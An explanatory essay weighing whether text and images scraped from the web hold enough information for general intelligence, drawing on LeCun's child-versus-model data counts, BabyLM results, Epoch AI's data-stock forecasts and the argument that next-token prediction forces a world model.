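# Whether text and images scraped from the internet contain enough information to yield general intelligence

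## What the question asks

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting what comes next from the words so far. The companies that build them collect much of the training text from public web pages, a practice called scraping, and many current models also train on pictures from the same pages. The success of these models has started a dispute over whether the text and still images people have put online contain enough information for a machine to acquire general intelligence, meaning the ability to do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones. Some researchers think they do, given a good enough learner. Others think general intelligence requires something that web pages don't contain, such as perception or action.

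Suppose engineers trained a model on every written description of riding a bicycle and every photograph of someone doing it. The descriptions would include children's manuals, accident reports, racing memoirs and engineering papers with equations for how a bicycle leans and steers. The model could learn from them that a rider turns right by first nudging the handlebars to the left, which most cyclists do every day but few could explain. It could answer an examiner's questions about riding and plausibly write a program to balance a robot on two wheels, but it is much less clear that it could ride. Hardly anyone has written down how hard a palm presses on the grip in the half-second before a fall, and a photograph doesn't show the motion that the rider has to correct. An optimist can reply that the equations roughly determine that pressure, and that a robot could learn the rest in an afternoon.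 People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether the text and photographs contained the information needed to ride.

### How a model learns from text and pictures

To train a model on text, a program first splits each document into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts each number slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the token to be predicted is already in it.

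The measure of error is the loss, the model's average surprise at the text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, its surprise was −log₂ p bits, so 2 bits for a probability of one quarter, 1 bit for one half, and nothing if the model was certain and right. Over N tokens the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Loss on real text has a minimum above zero, because no learner can tell which of two equally apt words a writer picked. A learner can reduce its loss toward that minimum by learning many kinds of regularity, including grammar, facts of geography and, where a sentence depends on it, which way a bicycle falls.

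Images need an extra step before a model can process them. One common method cuts an image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the model processes much as it does a word. An image 224 pixels on a side, cut into patches 16 pixels on a side, becomes 196 patches. Web pages often pair images with text, either in a caption or in the description that publishers add for blind readers. A model can be trained to produce the text from the patches or to match each image with its text from among many. Both tasks teach it to associate words with how things look. But a caption seldom records what happened a second later or what the person in the picture could feel.

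The phrase "language model" no longer distinguishes text-only systems from those that also process images. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses it in some places for text-only systems and in others for models that also process images and code. A claim that "language models" cannot do something may therefore be about text alone or about text and images together.

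Prediction of this kind makes up pretraining, usually the first and largest stage of training. A pretrained model continues documents. To turn it into an assistant that answers questions, engineers add post-training, which trains the model further on demonstrations, people's ratings of its answers, and rewards for success at tasks. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder described the usual procedure, in which the model gets a problem, takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution, and receives a score at the end that serves as the training signal for every step. The data therefore come from the model's own attempts. Sutskever also said, based on talk on social media rather than published figures, that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.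 If that is right, a finished system's high score is not enough to show what the scraped data contributed.

### Narrow and broad general intelligence

Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding human learning and reasoning in virtually any domain. The answer depends largely on which domains count. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever called AGI "an ambiguous term" and remarked that an average college student would qualify. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, objects to the word "general" because he considers human intelligence itself quite specialized.

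The definition of general intelligence matters most to this dispute in whether it includes physical tasks. The narrow sense covers work a person could do at a desk entirely through a screen, such as proving a theorem, drafting a contract, or diagnosing a bicycle's wobble from the rider's emailed complaint. The broad sense adds physical skill, so the system must also be able to ride the bicycle, or at least control a body that can.

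LeCun's favourite examples all belong to the broad sense. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) pointed out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours and a 10-year-old can clear a dinner table at the first attempt. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports him citing the absence of household robots and fully self-driving cars as proof that language models have missed something. These are serious counterexamples in the broad sense, but they provide little evidence about the narrow sense. They fit a pattern that roboticists call Moravec's paradox, in which the skills that people find easy tend to be the hardest for machines.

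A system that is generally intelligent in the broad sense is also generally intelligent in the narrow sense, but the reverse isn't true, so it is consistent to answer yes for desk work and no for physical work such as cooking. Whether that answer holds up depends on how much desk work draws on bodily knowledge. A surveyor who judges a cracked wall from a photograph is doing desk work, as is a nurse who advises patients by telephone. If their judgement rests on things that can only be learned by handling walls and patients, gaps in physical understanding will show up in desk work too. If earlier surveyors and nurses have together written down what matters, the gaps may be limited to physical work. LeCun expects them to affect both. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports his complaint that almost none of the current "agentic" systems,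 which take actions as well as answer questions, can predict what their actions will bring about.

Some writers use a higher standard than either sense. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that it can produce systems that surpass people in fields such as mathematics and science. One can share this doubt about superhuman ability and still think that scraped data is enough to reach human-level ability.

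### Information, extraction, sufficiency

"The web contains enough information" runs three questions together.

The first question is whether the scraped data contain enough information for a learner with unlimited time and computing power to recover whatever it needs for the task. A record can contain more information than it appears to. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens that makes this exact. The state of a pendulum at any moment consists of two numbers, position and velocity. If only the position is recorded, at regular intervals, no single reading gives the velocity, but a run of readings does. Takens showed that for a smooth system whose state takes n numbers, runs of 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity will, under mild conditions, contain a faithful copy of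 the whole dynamics. But the theorem requires one fixed law and one fixed instrument, while the web is the work of millions of people with different purposes who mostly leave out what their readers already know. The theorem therefore shows that a limited record can be enough, but doesn't settle whether the scraped data are.

If the information is missing, someone has to collect new data, because neither a better algorithm nor a larger computer will help. The axioms of mathematics are online, and an unlimited learner could derive any theorem that follows from them, although Silver and Sutton list new theorems among the things that existing human data cannot capture. It could not, in general, derive the result of an experiment that nobody has run if the known laws leave the outcome open.

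The theorem case is a question of extraction, meaning whether a learner that people could afford to build can get the information out. The product of two large prime numbers contains enough information to determine the primes, but no known method for ordinary computers recovers them in reasonable time when the numbers are large enough. Facts about balance may be similarly hard to recover from the scrape, spread over a million anecdotes. If extraction is the obstacle, the remedy is better learning methods or more computing power, with the same data. Sutskever recently made a complaint of this type when he told Patel that current models generalize "dramatically worse than people", and that a teenager who has taken in a tiny fraction of the pretraining data knows less than a model but knows it more deeply. (A teenager also has a body and an evolved brain, so the comparison does not isolate the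 learning method.) The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) make the same distinction in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*. They assume, without testing it, that the diversity of the training data limits how well a system can generalize in the physical world, while architecture and computing power determine how efficiently it approaches that limit.

There remains sufficiency: is the scrape enough alone, or only as a starting point? The Shanghai team take the second view of physical skill. They propose a funnel with billions of web videos at the wide end, a filtered and partly synthetic set in the middle, and a small body of real robot data at the tip. The web supplies breadth and the robots supply precision. (Video already goes beyond text and still images, so even the wide end is richer than the material in dispute.)

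A "yes, alone" would mean that builders could reach general intelligence with the data they have already collected. It presupposes that the data contain enough information and that the information can be extracted. "Only as a starting point" is compatible with almost any answer to those two questions, and its practical meaning depends on how hard it is to get the rest. Where a computer can check the work, as with programs and formal proofs, a model can easily practise millions of times. Robots have much less to learn from. Sutskever told Patel that OpenAI had given up robotics because there was so little data, and that even a hundred robots, already a giant operation, would not have produced much. The hypothetical cyclist that needs one afternoon of practice and the one that needs ten thousand hours both fall under "starting point", though most people would say that scraped data had nearly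 solved the problem for the first and hardly helped the second.

### World models, weak and strong

Arguments about extraction often depend on whether a network has formed a world model, an internal representation that tracks the state of some part of the world. Researchers use the term in a weak and a strong sense, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two.

In the weak sense, it is enough that an observer can read a quantity from the network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way from input to output. Researchers do the reading with a probe, a small model that they train for this one purpose. Li and colleagues give the idea a precise form. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the text or image that it gives rise to, and f₁ the first part of the network, so that f₁(α(w)) are the activations. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function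 g, for instance a linear one, such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, φ(w) might be its position on a floor plan. In practice the equation holds only approximately. The function g has to be simple because a complicated probe could do the work itself and credit the network with it.

Counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear picture of such things as geography. When a probe finds a map of the world's cities inside a language model, the map may have been present in those counts, and the network may have contributed little. The finding is then weaker evidence of the network's ability to extract information, but it is still equally strong evidence that the text contained the map.

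A network may also contain a quantity that can be read from it but that it doesn't use. Li and colleagues therefore ask for a causal test, and illustrate it with a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when that unit was held at zero and positive ones when it was held at one, which showed that the unit influenced the output.

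In the strong sense, which LeCun described in the lecture that Brown University reported, a world model predicts the state that would result from taking an imagined action in the current state. A system can use such a model to plan. A unit that tracks the mood of a review makes no such predictions. In the bicycle case, a weak world model would let a probe read the angle of lean while the network processes a description of a ride. With a strong one, the system could predict what will happen if the handlebars go left now, compare that with holding them straight, and choose.

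Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, for later work. So a successful probe does not refute LeCun, and a failure at planning does not show that the network lacks a representation of the state. Correct answers alone settle neither point, because a lookup table can play perfect noughts and crosses without anything one would call a model of the game.

### The main positions

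Sutskever said in the 2023 interview that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. Brodsky quotes LeCun as saying that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on linguistic form, the marks and strings themselves, cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends by it. Silver and Sutton hold that the next large gains must come from experience, meaning data an agent generates by acting in an environment and observing the results.

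These claims conflict less directly than the tone of the debate suggests. Sutskever's claim is conditional on predicting *well enough*, and by 2025 he was stressing that pretraining data are finite and that current models generalize less well than humans. Bender and Koller make a strict claim about information, that no amount of form would help. But they allow that a system could learn some meaning from text joined to other evidence, and in their thought experiment with photographs they stipulate that nothing connects the photographs to the text. In scraped data, captions do connect images to text, so their argument applies more directly to text alone than to the whole scrape.

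According to The Next Web, LeCun thinks that even images turned into tokens and mixed with text miss most of what governs the physical world. He supports this partly by comparing the number of bytes in all the text online with the number a four-year-old has taken in by eye.

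## How much data there is, compared with what a child receives

LeCun has drawn the same conclusion from two versions of his comparison between what a child sees and what a language model reads. The child has received about fifty times as many bytes as the model in the earlier version, and roughly the same number in the later one.

### LeCun's two calculations

Both versions of the calculation assume that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours (about eleven hours a day, or 57.6 million seconds) and that about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. In the earlier version, which Le (2025) writes out in *Model Distillation*, each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, so the two eyes deliver 20 megabytes a second, or about 10¹⁵ bytes in four years. LeCun's 2024 slides put the text at 10¹³ tokens, or 7.5 trillion words. At 2 bytes a token, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, and someone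 reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need 170,000 years to finish it.

gentic.news' *The Intelligence Gap* reports the later version, in which the text has grown to 30 trillion words, or about 10¹⁴ bytes. The child's total has shrunk to the same figure, because LeCun now allows each fibre only 1 byte a second.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds awake by age four | 5.8 × 10⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁷ |
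| Optic nerve fibres, both eyes | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁶ |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| Child's total, in bytes | about 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁴ |
| Model's text, in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁴ |
| Ratio of child to model | about 50 | about 1 |

The factor of fifty comes from a tenfold drop in the child's total and a fivefold increase in the text. Despite this change, LeCun still saw language models as essentially a dead end in April 2026, Brown University reported.

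In an interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun used the earlier figures and said that words could probably not give a machine a world model because "there's just not enough information there". That claim is about quantity, so it ought to be weaker now that the quantities have turned out to be equal. LeCun can still say that a child takes in as many bytes in four years as the largest collections of text contain. This is a good reason for a company to look at video, but it doesn't show that the text lacks anything.

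When a child and a language model receive the same amount of data, the argument has to rest on what the child can do with it, such as clearing a table, which a language model can't do. Counting bytes can't show whether this is because the visual data contain information that the text lacks or because the child's brain extracts more from each byte.

### From bytes to knowledge

The two sides of the comparison also count bytes differently. Two bytes per token is roughly the space a computer needs to store which token comes next. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information to someone who knows the language. A four-character token therefore carries about half a byte, so the 10¹³ tokens in the earlier version of the comparison carry only about 5 × 10¹² bytes.

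The visual total also shrinks under estimates that the optic nerves transmit about 1 to 10 megabits a second, which comes to between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes over 16,000 hours. Even these totals overstate how much new information the child receives, because one moment looks much like the next. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes at LeCun's later rate, but learns almost nothing after the first glance.

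*On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a 2023 blog post, calculates how much data a child would have to receive per second to match a language model. It divides the 22.4 trillion bits of text used to train Meta's Llama 65B by the 47.3 million seconds that a three-year-old has been awake, which gives 474,000 bits, or about 59 kilobytes, per second. If a second of experience contains more than that, the child has received more data than the model. Whether it does depends on whether one counts the whole scene or only what has changed in it. A small digital photograph easily exceeds 59 kilobytes, but a written note of everything that changed in a room since the previous second would usually be far smaller.

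Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, raised a similar objection with LeCun, that people have already compressed their knowledge into language, so a byte of text may hold more information than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that language only approximates what people perceive and think, and that much of what they do, such as building something out of wood, relies on mental models that have little to do with words. Le records that LeCun also responded to the objection that video is redundant, saying that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a model learns by predicting one part of the data from another, as language models do.

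A learner does need some redundancy. In perfectly compressed data, no part helps to predict any other, so a learner that works by prediction has nothing to find. But redundancy isn't enough. A day-long film of a blank wall is almost entirely redundant and teaches very little. The useful measure is how much structure a learner can find in the data, which the theory of prediction treats separately from the number of bytes.

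LeCun's own account of video also counts against comparing raw bytes. He told Fridman that when a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the texture of the carpet or the painting on the wall. His alternative programme trains models to predict a summary of a scene rather than its pixels. If a good learner should ignore much of the visual detail, the bytes that encode it shouldn't count towards the child's advantage in data.

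People produce far less information than they take in. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. At 1 bit per character that is 10 bits a second, and estimates for other skilled behaviour are similar. Someone who acted at this rate for all 16,000 hours would produce 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of what LeCun thinks the eyes take in over that time.

Even so, 72 megabytes of knowledge may not be enough to act as the child does, because a person uses only a small part of what they know at any moment and must be ready for situations that never arise. Text is a record of human output, and by that measure the web holds a lot of it. At 10 bits a second, a person would have to type for more than 120,000 years without a break to produce the text in LeCun's earlier version. The estimate counts only which key the typist chose, not how hard the finger pressed,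 so it leaves out the kind of detail that the would-be cyclist lacks.

Children born blind are a more direct test of the argument from quantity. They receive none of the visual bytes in LeCun's table, yet they learn to speak, reason and follow a profession. Even if touch takes the place of sight, the nerves that serve it have many fewer fibres than the optic nerves, so these children receive far less data in total without a matching loss of general intelligence. People who are both deaf and blind are stronger evidence against the argument.

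What survives of LeCun's position is a claim about the kind of data. A blind child still handles objects, moves about and sees their plans fail or succeed in the ordinary sense of the word, none of which happens to a model that reads web pages. (What blind people know about colour and appearance is a separate matter, and has its own experiments.)

### Words heard and words read

If the data is measured in words, though, language models receive far more than children do. According to research reviewed by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, children have heard around 50 million words by the age of five, when they process syntax much as adults do. Even at 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day, a deliberately absurd estimate in *AI Learning Efficiency*, a child would hear only 105 million words by age four. LeCun's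 figures for language models, 7.5 trillion words in his earlier version and 30 trillion in the later one, are 150,000 and 600,000 times the 50 million that a five-year-old has heard.

The psychologist Michael Frank put the gap at four to five orders of magnitude in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), and offered three possible explanations. Children may start with concepts that models lack, such as the idea of a lasting object. They hear words while they see and handle the things the words refer to. And their input is social and interactive. A parent notices what a child is looking at, names it, and responds when the child gets the name wrong. If inborn concepts account for most of the gap, a better-designed learner might close it with text alone. If seeing or interaction accounts for most of it, learning from text alone might always be inefficient,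 though not necessarily inadequate, since a model can read so much more text.

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how well models learn language from about as many words as a child receives. Entrants train models on fewer than 10 million words in one track and fewer than 100 million in another. Most of the testing concerns grammar. BLiMP, the most widely used test, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5.

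The best model Bazin and colleagues found in the results scored 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after training on 100 million, so ten times as much data raised the score by only 0.05. Individual people score close to 0.9, and their pooled judgements score 0.96.

The small models do much worse on the constructions that linguists argue about most. To turn "the girl who is singing is tall" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause, rather than the first. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few examples to learn such rules from the data alone, and must therefore be born with constraints on the grammars they consider. A model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on a test of these constructions. It scored barely above chance on the items about forming questions, as did the same type of model trained on 50 million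 words.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has not refuted Chomsky's argument, as some researchers claim, and has not confirmed it either.

Even these scores overstate how well the models learn from the kind of input a child receives. Most of the models were trained on their data between three and ten times over, while a child hears a conversation once. The organisers have defended this repetition by arguing that people can return to things they remember, though recent rounds limit entrants to ten passes. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first round's training text was the sort of language children meet. The highest-scoring model was trained on a mixture of the official data, filtered educational web pages, and text generated by a much larger language model. Only about 10% of that mixture was speech addressed to children.

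Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training models on speech addressed to children. Models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from transcribed family conversations or from Wikipedia, although the child-oriented data gave better results in another experiment. Presenting the text in order from simple to complex hasn't reliably helped either. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways. It may also mean that the transcripts leave out what makes such speech useful to a child, such as who is talking and what they are pointing at. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 round, which extends the challenge to Dutch and Chinese.

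Models trained on trillions of words write grammatically, so text does contain the information needed to learn grammar. The difficulty is in extracting it, and more training text can make up for that. This works well for grammar because every sentence is an example of it. It works less well for things people rarely write down, such as how a falling cyclist shifts their weight, because a model that needs thousands of examples may find only a few.

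### What a genome can hold

If children start with concepts that models lack, evolution must have supplied them, and DNA has a limited capacity. The human genome contains about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes 2 bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes.

A child inherits two copies of the genome, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little information. The rough upper limit on what parents can pass on through DNA is therefore less than a gigabyte, and the same DNA has to specify the liver and the skeleton as well as the brain. Llama 65B has 65 billion adjustable numbers, which at 2 bytes each take up more than 170 times as much space as one copy of the genome.

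This rules out the explanation that children need so few words because they inherit something like a library of facts about the world. What they inherit must be compact, such as rules for wiring the brain and adjusting its connections, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, or a rough expectation that objects persist.

A small amount of inherited information can still matter a great deal. The program that trains a language model is also short compared with the model it produces, and most programs of that length would learn nothing. The human equivalent evolved through hundreds of millions of years of variation and selection in animals. The ceiling on inherited information limits only the size of the result. It doesn't measure how much experience went into producing that result or how hard it would be for engineers to produce something equally good. It also isn't a strict limit on what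 a newborn brain contains, since the egg cell, the womb and the growing body all affect how the brain develops.

The human genome sequence is online, in files smaller than many films, but nobody has been able to work out from it how a child learns.

### The stock of public text and images

The amount of text that exists limits how long models can make up for inefficient learning by training on more of it. *Will we run out of data* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of that amount. The researchers took 100 words whose frequency in web text they knew, looked up how many results Google reported for each, and estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 to 1,200 billion. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. After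 allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the index contains 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

They then adjusted the estimate for text quality and repeated training. Much web text is spam or repetition, and filtering experiments led them to think that 10% to 40% of what remains after removing duplicates is fit for training. But a model can usefully be trained on the same text more than once, which they treated as increasing the supply up to fivefold. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) summarize the revised estimate as an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure counts repeated uses of the same text, so the amount of distinct text is smaller.

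To forecast when developers would use all the public text, Villalobos and colleagues combined the past growth of training sets, about 2.4 times a year, with a projection of available computing power. Their median date was 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. Developers often train a small model on more text than would be most efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run. Doing so by a factor of five would move the median date to 2027.

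Such forecasts can change quickly. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They changed the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than curated collections, and that training on the same text more than once did little harm. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* kept the range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and again concluded that the largest training runs could use up public text before 2030.

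The estimate for images is much cruder. Villalobos and colleagues assume that people have taken a couple of trillion photographs a year for ten years, and they treat each photograph as equivalent to 30 tokens of text. The total is a few hundred trillion tokens, about the same as the estimate for text. But this counts every photograph taken, and people post only some of them on public pages. The figure of 30 tokens is a compromise between one estimate of 3 and the hundreds that image models often use.

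Estimates of the total stock of data depend on how one converts images and video into an equivalent amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues thought that images and video together would not prevent a shortage. Using current models' way of counting tokens, Epoch AI later calculated that images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, but it warned that nobody knows how to measure their equivalence to text. YouTube's users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, so they match the 16,000 hours in LeCun's calculation in about half an hour.

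Running out of new text would not stop progress suddenly. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers could keep enlarging their models without adding data, and that the gains would level off only after matching those from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They also expect synthetic data (text generated by models) and more efficient learning methods to help.

Llama 3, one of the largest models of 2024 with published figures, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the estimated stock of text is about 20 times that. Models already train on more than 100,000 times as many words as a child hears. If a skill is still missing after that, a twentyfold increase in text is unlikely to produce it unless the model also learns much more from each page.

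## The theoretical case that prediction forces a model of the world

How much a model can learn from a page depends on what it takes to predict the page. Optimists argue that text is caused partly by how the world is, and that a reader who knows the causes can predict the text better than one who knows only which words tend to go together. Training improves prediction, so on this view it pushes a model towards representing the causes.

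Sutskever gave a well-known version of this argument in a conversation with Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates the conversation to the day after GPT-4 launched. In Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network that compresses text very well learns a representation of the process that produced it. He gives the example of a detective novel in which, on the last page, the detective gathers the suspects and announces that the murderer's name will come next. Anyone who can reliably predict that name has presumably worked out who did it.

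The link between prediction and causes has an exact form. Let p be the true probabilities of the next token, given everything before it, and q the model's probabilities. The expected loss is

E[−log₂ q] = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the surprise no model can avoid. D(p‖q), the sum of p log₂(p/q) over all tokens, is the extra surprise from having the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when q equals p. Suppose two detective novels are identical up to the culprit's name, except for a railway timetable in chapter three that clears the doctor in one and the gardener in the other. The true probabilities for that name then differ. A model that makes the same prediction for both novels has extra surprise on at least one of them, and it can remove that surprise only by making its prediction depend on the timetable.

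A perfect predictor must distinguish any two situations that would lead to different text. It doesn't have to reason like a detective, since any internal process that separates the cases is enough. But it gains nothing by distinguishing situations that would lead to the same text. Sutskever treats this limitation more as a matter of speed than as a hard limit. He told Huang that visual facts leak into text slowly, and that a model can compensate by reading trillions of words.

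### The last fractions of a bit

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes what a model learns as its loss falls, using rough figures.

| Loss, in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: it gives every character code the same probability |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces come |
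| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | To predict as well as a person |

The later improvements are tiny. Gwern estimates that a model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that a character died ten sentences ago improves prediction by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that once a model has learned the easy regularities, it can only improve by getting causes, motives and logic right.

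The detective novel fits this pattern. A reader who thinks five suspects are equally likely has a prediction loss of log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, on the culprit's name. Averaged over a novel with 500,000 characters of text, that loss is about 0.000005 bits per character.

Gwern also offers an explanation for why a model would move beyond shallow methods. Networks memorize first because it's easy, but memorizing takes up more room as the data become more varied. A table of sums for every pair of two-digit numbers has 8,100 entries. For ten-digit numbers it would have about 8 × 10¹⁹, but the method of adding columns and carrying would be no longer than before. With enough arithmetic in the data, the simplest way to predict the sums is to use that method.

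But the loss is an average, so it can fall even if the model never works out who the murderer is in a detective novel. Getting slightly better at spelling surnames might lower the loss more than working out the ending of every detective novel. A model could also guess the murderer without following the clues, by learning that authors often choose the least likely suspect or by training on a review that gives the ending away.

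Larger models may also improve without learning new concepts. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes one part of the loss to interference between the many features packed into a network's limited width, and finds that this part is roughly inversely proportional to the width. Another part shrinks because additional layers average out errors. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* attributes the better feel of each new generation to greater reliability. If each step of a 1,000-step task succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole task succeeds 37% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 99.99% raises the rate for the whole task to 90%, an improvement that a user could easily mistake for a new ability.

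The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* raises the possibility that most of what people mean by general intelligence depends on a final reduction in loss too small to measure without a vastly larger test set. If so, the argument that prediction forces a model of the world would be correct but of no practical use.

Gwern had similar doubts. He writes that the argument long struck him as a magic trick, logically sound but unconvincing, because a model might need more text than exists or might use all its capacity on surface detail. GPT-3's success changed his mind. It was good evidence that surface detail doesn't use up a model's capacity, but it couldn't show how much further models would improve.

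The comparison with people is less firm than it looks in the table. Gwern puts the gap between models and people at more than 0.4 bits per character, but his source for English is Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate from guessing experiments, which ranges from 0.6 to 1.3 bits, a range wider than the gap. He also says a model would understand everything if it predicted as well as a person "for every string", but the measured loss is an average over strings. A model could therefore match a person's average by remembering more names and dates while reasoning worse.

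Even a perfect predictor of the web would only predict what the web is likely to say next. Beren (2025), in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience*, recalls a hope that one could type "The solution to alignment is:" and get a good answer to the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A perfect predictor would continue the sentence as the people who write such sentences do, and they haven't solved the problem. (Sutskever told Patel that he rejects the idea that prediction can't surpass human performance, which is a separate dispute.)

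### Many partial descriptions of one world

Text is a one-dimensional string and the world it describes has more dimensions, but many partial descriptions of the same thing can together determine it. For example, ten cities on a flat map have two coordinates each, or 20 numbers in total. Sliding the whole map sideways, sliding it up or down, or rotating it doesn't change the distances between cities, so the layout itself takes only 20 − 3 = 17 numbers. Ten cities form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so there are 45 distances that depend on only 17 numbers. Together, these distances determine the map except for its position, its orientation and whether it is a mirror image.

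You can draw the map from the list by putting city A anywhere and city B at the right distance from it. The distances from C to A and B leave two possible places for C, which are mirror images, and either will do. Each of the seven remaining cities needs three distances, two to narrow its position to a pair of places and a third to pick one of them (provided A, B and C aren't in a line). That takes 1 + 2 + 7 × 3 = 24 distances, and you can then use the map to predict the other 21.

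The saving grows with the number of cities. A set of n cities has n(n − 1)/2 distances but only 2n − 3 free coordinates, so a thousand cities have 499,500 distances and 1,997 free coordinates. A model that stores the map needs about 250 times fewer numbers than one that stores the distances, and it can also predict distances that no page mentions.

Web pages rarely list exact distances. They more often include indirect evidence, such as how long a train takes or which town a storm reached first. Many such remarks are wrong, and some that mention Paris refer to Paris, Texas. The surplus of constraints helps because a false distance conflicts with the true ones, but it doesn't help against an error that everyone has copied. Photographs can add constraints too, since several flat views of one building limit what shape it can have. Some researchers go further and expect text and image models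 to converge on similar representations of the world, a claim that has its own evidence.

Distances between cities don't determine which way is north, however many there are. A sentence stating that one city lies north of another would help, and an ordinary photograph of a known place can show whether the map or its mirror image is correct. The distances also contain no information about what a city is like, which has to come from other descriptions.

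The same reasoning applies to the cyclist. In a steady turn, the angle of lean θ, the speed v and the radius r of the curve satisfy approximately

tan θ = v² / (g r),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Any account that mentions two of the three gives the third: at 5 metres a second around a curve of 10 metres' radius, the lean is about 14 degrees. The pressure of a palm on the grip isn't in this equation. Fuller equations of steering include it, but they also bring in quantities such as the stiffness of the rider's arms, which hardly anyone reports. Further descriptions can fill the gap only if they add more constraints than unknowns.

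### The ideal learner

A learner that always found the shortest description of its data would find the map. Statisticians call this the principle of minimum description length, and Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it as

L(x) = min over H of [L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)].

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down a model H, and −log₂ P(x | H) is the number of further bits needed to write down the data x using that model. A list of the distances between every pair of a thousand cities takes about 10 million bits, at 20 bits a number. The cities' coordinates take about 40,000 bits, plus the length of a short program that calculates the distances from them using Pythagoras's theorem.

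In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every computer program for assigning probabilities to data. It starts by giving a program of k bits the weight 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then raises the weight of programs that predict well and combines the predictions of all the programs.

Suppose a program K bits long describes the true source. The mixture includes that program, so it assigns any data at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the source does. The ideal learner's total loss is therefore at most K bits more than the true source's, however much data arrives. If the program is a billion bits long and the data is the 10¹³ tokens in LeCun's earlier comparison, the excess averages at most 0.0001 bits per token.

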